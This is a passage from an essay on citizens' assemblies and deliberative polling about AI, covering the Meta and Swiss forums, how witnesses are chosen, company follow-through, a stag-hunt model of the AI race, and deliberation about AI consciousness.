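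The institutional version of the argument needs evidence too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

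### Choosing witnesses for a citizens' panel

One compromise between voters and experts is for policy to follow what the public would want if it were well informed. Nobody can observe that directly, but some researchers try to estimate it with a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Anderson suggested a version called deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the procedure. Organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policy questions people from opposing parties can move closer.

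Laypeople in a mini-public have more time than a television viewer and can question the experts. But somebody else usually chooses the experts, as a podcast host or a reporter does. The arrangements have varied a lot for AI:

| Event | Who took part | Subject | Who informed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | An advisory committee vetted the briefings and supplied many of the experts |
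| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | How AI agents should behave | Academics and nonprofits vetted the briefings, and some also served as experts |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general | A professor from the organising centre, two members of parliament and a speaker from a nonprofit, among others |

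*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these, which Meta ran with Stanford University. Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals. Afterwards, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. But agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in each of those two countries.

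Chang and colleagues say their results apply to each country's whole population, which seems too strong a claim. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom about a third were interested in taking part. Of those invited, 39% turned up, while 74% of the people assigned to a comparison group completed its final survey. Weighting the answers by age, sex and education does not correct for the possibility that people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots already like them more than most people do.

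The Swiss assembly is smaller but easier to follow in detail. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, 177 people volunteered for all four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points on an evenly split vote. The assembly's 20 proposals are therefore better evidence of what informed citizens can come up with than of what the Swiss public would support.

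The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly and helped pay for it. EPFL professor Marcel Salathé was one of the organisers, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. The members later called for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where the money should go. They also asked for an independent body to audit AI, and they may have been right that Swiss research needs more money. But most people would be suspicious if a company had organised an assembly that recommended giving it public funds.

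The members gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. They probably would have noticed a blatant sales pitch, but laypeople find it much harder to notice what a speaker leaves out. Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Loss of control over advanced AI is not on that list or among the five main issues the assembly chose, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned about it. The members did say they wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions on its own. On average, they left with a more favourable view of AI.

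If members of a public panel leave with a more favourable view of AI, they may have learned something, or the speakers may have liked AI. Comparing them with people who did not attend would not separate these explanations. Organisers could test for the speakers' influence by randomly assigning members to hear different sets of speakers. If one group heard Bengio, another heard LeCun, and the two groups reached opposite recommendations, their advice would mostly reflect the choice of speaker.

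Organisers of a panel on extinction could choose witnesses whose views match the surveys. At least half of Grace and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 5% or less, so at least three of six witnesses should too. This would be fairer than inviting one guest from each extreme, but it might not be enough, because Schmid and colleagues found that viewers of a vaccine debate took little notice of how many experts were on each side. Members would probably learn more if the witnesses had to answer each other's objections in front of them.

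### Whether anyone acted

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to The Living Library's summary of a report by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr. The companies usually also choose the question. Meta's forum asked how humanlike a chatbot should be, and the Industry-Wide Forum asked what AI agents should do for their users. Neither event let participants decide whether a company should build a more powerful model.

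Six companies took part in the Industry-Wide Forum, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. The public participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, unless there were safeguards such as asking the user to approve each action. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". A company could say this whether it was already doing what the public wanted or just planned to change nothing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event a possible "blueprint for continued discussion" and doesn't commit Meta to any specific change.

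Anthropic went a little further and worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have 1,000 people draft principles for AI, as Tech Policy Press recounts. The company trained an experimental model on those principles in 2023, and later added one about accessibility for disabled people to the rules for its commercial models. The public's input did change those rules, but the change was small and easy for the company to make.

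Governments have mostly heard recommendations to hold citizens' assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026, when its vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one. The Swiss organisers describe their assembly's proposals as a "working basis" for further debate, and no authority had promised to adopt them.

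In October 2025, Stanford ran a deliberation about Colorado's act on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate comparison groups. Legislators can use results about specific clauses more easily than a general wish for responsible AI.

Taiwan is the best example of a government that acted on public input. In 2024 its digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. About 450 took part, and parliament passed a law that summer requiring platforms to verify advertisers. But almost everyone opposes fraud, so the participants did not have to resolve a dispute between eminent scientists.

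Audrey Tang, who ran that ministry, now wants to apply the method to a much harder question. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of AI development. They compare the race between companies to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to give up. On this view, companies and countries would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, so they need verification and a witness every side believes. Landemore and Tang argue that assessors who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own standards can't reassure a rival government.

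Landemore and Tang's argument depends on what the companies want. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 3, racing at 2 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too, so a trusted witness could change its decision. But if racing while its rival slows down is worth 4 to it instead, it does better by racing whatever the rival does, and reassurance alone would not stop it. Landemore and Tang think the companies' situation is closer to the first case. An assembly would also have to rely on specialists to tell it what the models could do, so every side would have to trust those specialists as well.

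### Deliberating about AI consciousness

Public deliberation about AI consciousness may have to work differently, because people might never agree on the facts. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* predicts confusion and sharp disagreement, and notes that experts and the public are already split. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) ask how a society could handle such disagreement well, and argue for continuing public deliberation, which could help people agree on policies even if they never agree about consciousness.

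People who disagree about whether AI can be conscious may still support the same policy for different reasons, which is called an overlapping consensus. For example, someone who thinks chatbots might suffer and someone who finds the idea absurd could both support a ban on chatbots that beg users not to leave, the first to prevent distress in the chatbot and the second to protect lonely users from manipulation. Where no such policy exists, people might accept a compromise that gives each side something. A country could let companies shut down old models, for instance, but require them to keep a copy in case later evidence shows that the models were conscious.

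Both researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose business would suffer if the public decided that its models had rights, so the company has an interest in policies that leave the question open. Their proposal still seems sensible, because the alternative is to let one side impose its view without good evidence. It also requires less of laypeople than Anderson's criteria do, since citizens can agree on such a ban without working out which philosopher to trust.

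Bales and Gabriel accept that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and say it needs mutual respect and "democratic hope". That slowness may matter more for AI than for most moral questions. A company can release a companion chatbot to millions of people in a day, and by the time an assembly has heard its witnesses, many users might be too attached to the chatbot to accept a compromise about it.
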